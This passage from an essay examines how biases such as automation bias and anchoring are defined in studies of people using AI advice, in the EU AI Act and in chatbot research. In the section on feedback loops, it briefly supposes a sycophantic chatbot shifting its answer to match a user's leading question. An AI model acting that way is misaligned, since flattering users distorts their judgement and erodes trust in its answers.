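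71.85 on the ordinary events + 5.82 on the unannounced events + 6 on the events with wrong instructions ≈ 83.68.

The last part gives this group full marks on six events, apparently because they never received the wrong instructions and so couldn't follow them. If they made mistakes on those events as often as on ordinary ones, their true total was lower. People can show automation bias and still do better with the machine than without it, as with chatbots that are usually right.

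The participants did not seem to overrate the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They made these estimates after the flights, when they had seen some of its failures, so they may have trusted it more during the flights. Even so, the estimates fit better with people following the aid to save effort than with people believing it was superior.

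Jovchevski and colleagues separate these two explanations, that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut and that they trust it more than it deserves. This leads them to distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone doesn't check readily available evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A traveller shows the weak form if she accepts a chatbot's claim that she needs no visa without checking the embassy's website. She shows the strong form if she reads on the website that she does need one and still believes the chatbot.

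Both forms require evidence that the user could have consulted. If someone accepts a wrong answer about an obscure detail in a film and has nothing at hand to contradict it, they have made a mistake but have not shown automation bias in this sense.

### Automation bias in law

Later definitions of automation bias often leave out the cause and the contradicting evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as users' tendency to rely too much on AI systems. Under this definition, the term means over-reliance itself rather than a particular explanation for it.

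Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to keep in mind their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. "Automatically relying" could include relying on a correct output, so on a literal reading the law counts some correct decisions as biased.

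The article covers only high-risk systems, so it may apply to a system that helps an employer choose job applicants but not to an ordinary chat about holiday plans. It also concerns only the people whose task is to oversee the system, not everyone who reads its output. These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay.

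In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the history of the legislation does not explain why. They call the definition legally expedient but "scientifically simplified". They also doubt that a breach could easily be proved, because evidence of a bias requires many decisions and a court usually examines only one or a few. For many decisions, nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been.

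One of their examples, which draws on work by Langer and colleagues, shows the difficulty. The provider of a hiring system promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, which gives

0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

An overseer who approves the list may have relied on the system without thinking, or may have judged that a difference of one person was no evidence of unfairness, since one more woman would have raised the figure to 100%. The outcome is the same either way. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at how the overseer worked, for example by checking time stamps. A decision made in two seconds would be suspicious, but not necessarily wrong.

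The law also addresses only the error of trusting a system too much. Overseers who learn to distrust a system may reject good outputs, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could have an incentive to encourage this. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human errors to errors that hand power to machines. That is a defensible political choice, but a psychologist would treat both errors as departures from good judgement.

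### Two ways to organise the field

One response to scattered definitions is to classify the biases. In *BIASeD*, Gulati and colleagues classify them by the stage of thinking at which an error arises, because psychologists do not agree on what causes the biases. Each stage contains four biases, and the table gives an invented example of one bias from each stage.

| Stage | Bias | How it could arise with a chatbot |
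|---|---|---|
| Presentation of information | Framing effect | "90% on time" attracts more people to a train than "10% late" |
| Interpretation | Base rate fallacy | A user takes a positive test as near-proof of a rare disease |
| Attribution of value | Halo effect | A friendly tone makes the chatbot's tax advice seem more accurate |
| Recall | Serial-position effect | A user remembers the first and last of seven hotels |
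| Decision | Status quo bias | A user keeps a phone contract because it is the current one |

The classification is useful for finding gaps because it covers biases that chatbot researchers seldom mention. But its 20 biases include neither automation bias nor confirmation bias, which the paper uses as an example elsewhere. They include the "take-the-best" heuristic, choosing between two options by the first cue that separates them, though Gigerenzer and others defend such simple rules as good reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts of bias. On one, a bias is an assumption that narrows the possibilities and need not be an error, so take-the-best could be on the list. On the other, a bias departs from a genuine norm, so take-the-best would belong there only where it leads to errors.

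Gulati and colleagues also distinguish three roles for an AI system: something people perceive, a participant in their decisions, and an observer that models their behaviour. A chatbot that recommends a phone contract can play all three at once, because its tone makes an impression, its advice shapes the choice, and it may store what the user said. An experiment with a classifier that only labels scans covers these roles much less fully.

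Von Felten instead proposes studying human and AI bias together. This "interactionist" view treats the outcome as a product of both sides, and "compound human-AI bias" means biases that amplify or reduce each other. Von Felten plans to start with an existing catalogue of cognitive biases, add those that researchers observe when people use AI, and match each to a remedy. Someone could use this view along with *BIASeD*, since *BIASeD* focuses on the stage at which an error arises and the interactionist view on how the error changes as it passes between a person and a machine.

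The interactionist view can describe conversations in which neither side alone explains the result. Its weakness is that the two biases may be defined against different norms. If a chatbot under-represents women among managers and a user overestimates the share of managers who are men, both errors concern the same quantity and can add up. But it isn't clear what it would mean to add a chatbot's social bias to a user's status quo bias. A claim that two biases compound needs one outcome and one norm for both sides.

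### Does a finding about AI advice hold for chatbots?

People often reason that if users of AI advice show a bias, chatbot users show it too, because chatbots give AI advice. This conclusion needs three premises:

1. The experiment with AI advice found an error, not a sensible response.
2. Whatever caused the error is also present when people use chatbots.
3. Nothing about a conversation removes or reverses the effect.

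The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment on anchoring in explainable AI by Nourani and colleagues (2021). People who saw the system's strengths early made significantly more errors later because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system.

Even the summaries of this experiment differ. Boonprakong and colleagues write that users were "told" that the system was accurate, while the survey describes what users encountered, which is a different anchor. The survey also describes the users with good first impressions as more prone to automation bias, so the same result is used to support claims about two biases.

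Whether the result shows an error depends on when the researchers compare the groups. Suppose a system answers 20 questions and gets 14 right. One group sees ten right answers first, followed by four right and six wrong. The other group sees the same two sets of ten in the opposite order. For someone who starts with no idea of the system's accuracy, a standard estimate is

(right answers seen + 1) / (answers seen + 2).

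After ten questions, the first group should estimate 11/12 ≈ 92% and the second 5/12 ≈ 42%, so they have good reason to rely on the system to different degrees. After 20 questions, both should estimate 15/22 ≈ 68%, and a remaining gap would suggest anchoring on the first impression. If the system might have changed between questions, recent answers should count for more, and the group that saw the failures last should trust it less. If that group trusted it more, the evidence of bias would be even stronger.

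Suppose the experiment passes this test. The second premise is plausible, since chatbot users also form first impressions, and an LLM's accuracy varies from subject to subject. Someone who gets good answers about recipes may go on to trust the chatbot about tax law. But participants in an experiment usually use an unfamiliar system, while many chatbot users have used theirs for months. By then, their first impression may have faded, or they may have stopped looking for evidence against it.

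The third premise is the weakest. A user who doubts a classifier's label can only accept or reject it, while a chatbot user can ask for a source, a calculation or arguments against the answer. The reply may expose an error and weaken a good first impression. It may also strengthen that impression if the chatbot defends its error fluently, or weaken it unfairly if the chatbot apologises for a correct answer. An experiment that doesn't allow follow-up questions can't show which of these outcomes is most common.

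Research on feedback loops comes closer to conversation. Von Felten describes experiments by Glickman and Sharot as the first evidence that biased AI can amplify people's biases over time, in judgements of perception, emotion and social matters. Accurate AI improved people's judgement. Von Felten and colleagues found, in separate work then under review, that unbiased advice from a disease screening tool helped users tell common diseases from rare ones.

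These results support the second premise, because they suggest that the influence isn't specific to one kind of task. How far they extend to chatbots depends on how the amplification happens. If people combine their own estimate with the AI's, and give the AI a weight w between 0 and 1, then

final error = (1 − w) × user's error + w × AI's error.

Suppose a user underestimates a journey by 10 minutes, the AI underestimates it by 30, and w is 0.5. The final estimate is 20 minutes too low. The AI has doubled the user's error, but the result can never be worse than the AI's own error. If the AI overestimates by 10 minutes instead, the two errors cancel.

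A chatbot can break this limit because its error is not fixed. If the user writes "It only takes half an hour, right?", a sycophantic chatbot may give a lower figure than it would for a neutral question, and the user may then lower their own estimate. Experiments with a system that does not adapt to the user could therefore understate the effect in a conversation. They could also overstate it, because a user can ask the chatbot how it arrived at its figure.

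It also matters whether a system's accuracy is known. Skitka could tell participants that the gauges were always right, and Rastogi and colleagues could tell theirs that a model was right 85% of the time. A chatbot's accuracy varies by subject, and users rarely have a perfect source to check it against. It is therefore harder to judge how much they should rely on an answer, and easier to mistake reasonable trust for bias. The effort of checking probably matters too. A pilot only has to look at another instrument, whereas a chatbot user has to open another page and find the relevant passage.

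The type of user also differs, and the evidence on the effect of experience is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong AI recommendations, but also a study in which experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. We therefore can't assume that untrained chatbot users are more error-prone than professionals. People also don't always favour the machine. Boonprakong and colleagues describe a robot experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which people preferred human experts' suggestions to a robot's, a preference the review also attributes to anchoring.

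An experimenter could test the transfer directly by showing the system's strengths or weaknesses first, and by giving its answers either as single outputs or in a chat with follow-up questions. Four groups would cover all combinations, with the same answers and the same accuracy throughout. The result of interest is how much the effect of order differs between single outputs and chat. If people follow about half of the wrong answers and each group has n people who each see one wrong answer, the standard error of that difference is about 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, the experimenter would need

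n ≈ (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

people per group, or more than 3,000 in total. Testing each person on several wrong answers would reduce this number. The cost helps to explain why researchers borrow results instead.

### Narrow or broad definitions?

A narrow definition keeps results comparable. The anchoring index works for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel and for a chatbot's question about the price of a boiler, because both involve two numbers and an estimate. It can't measure how strongly the credit-scoring team held to its first assumption. If "anchoring" covers both kinds of case, an average effect of anchoring has no clear meaning, and failing to replicate one result is not evidence about the other.

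Narrow definitions can also make researchers miss relevant effects. A definition of anchoring limited to numbers, like those from the spun wheel in the classic experiment, would exclude a first impression of an AI's accuracy. Broad terms also help people find related work. Boonprakong and colleagues count selective exposure and self-imposed filter bubbles as forms of confirmation bias, and a researcher who searched only for "confirmation bias" would miss papers that use those other terms instead.

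A broad name may suggest the wrong cause. In a study of computer alerts in health care, Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Suppose a doctor misses a tumour that the software did not mark. If the doctor trusted the software too much, a warning about its limits might help. If the software's marks elsewhere on the scan drew the doctor's attention away, the warning might do little, and it would be better to show the scan without marks first.

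A law can use a broader definition than an experiment can, because the law is meant to prevent harm from several causes. But a provider that has to reduce automation bias still needs to know which cause it is dealing with. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to the current state of research and to cover other biases too.

Boonprakong and colleagues recommend that research papers name the bias, define it explicitly, link it to the original work in psychology, and say when the definition applies only to a particular context. A new name for every variation would not help, and they note that psychologists already complain about redundant concepts in their field. A paper on first impressions of a chatbot could keep "anchoring" as a search term but describe its result as an effect of order on reliance. It should also state what users knew about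 the chatbot's accuracy and whether they could ask it questions. Readers could then compare the paper with the explainable AI experiment without assuming that either study measured the same thing as the wheel experiment.
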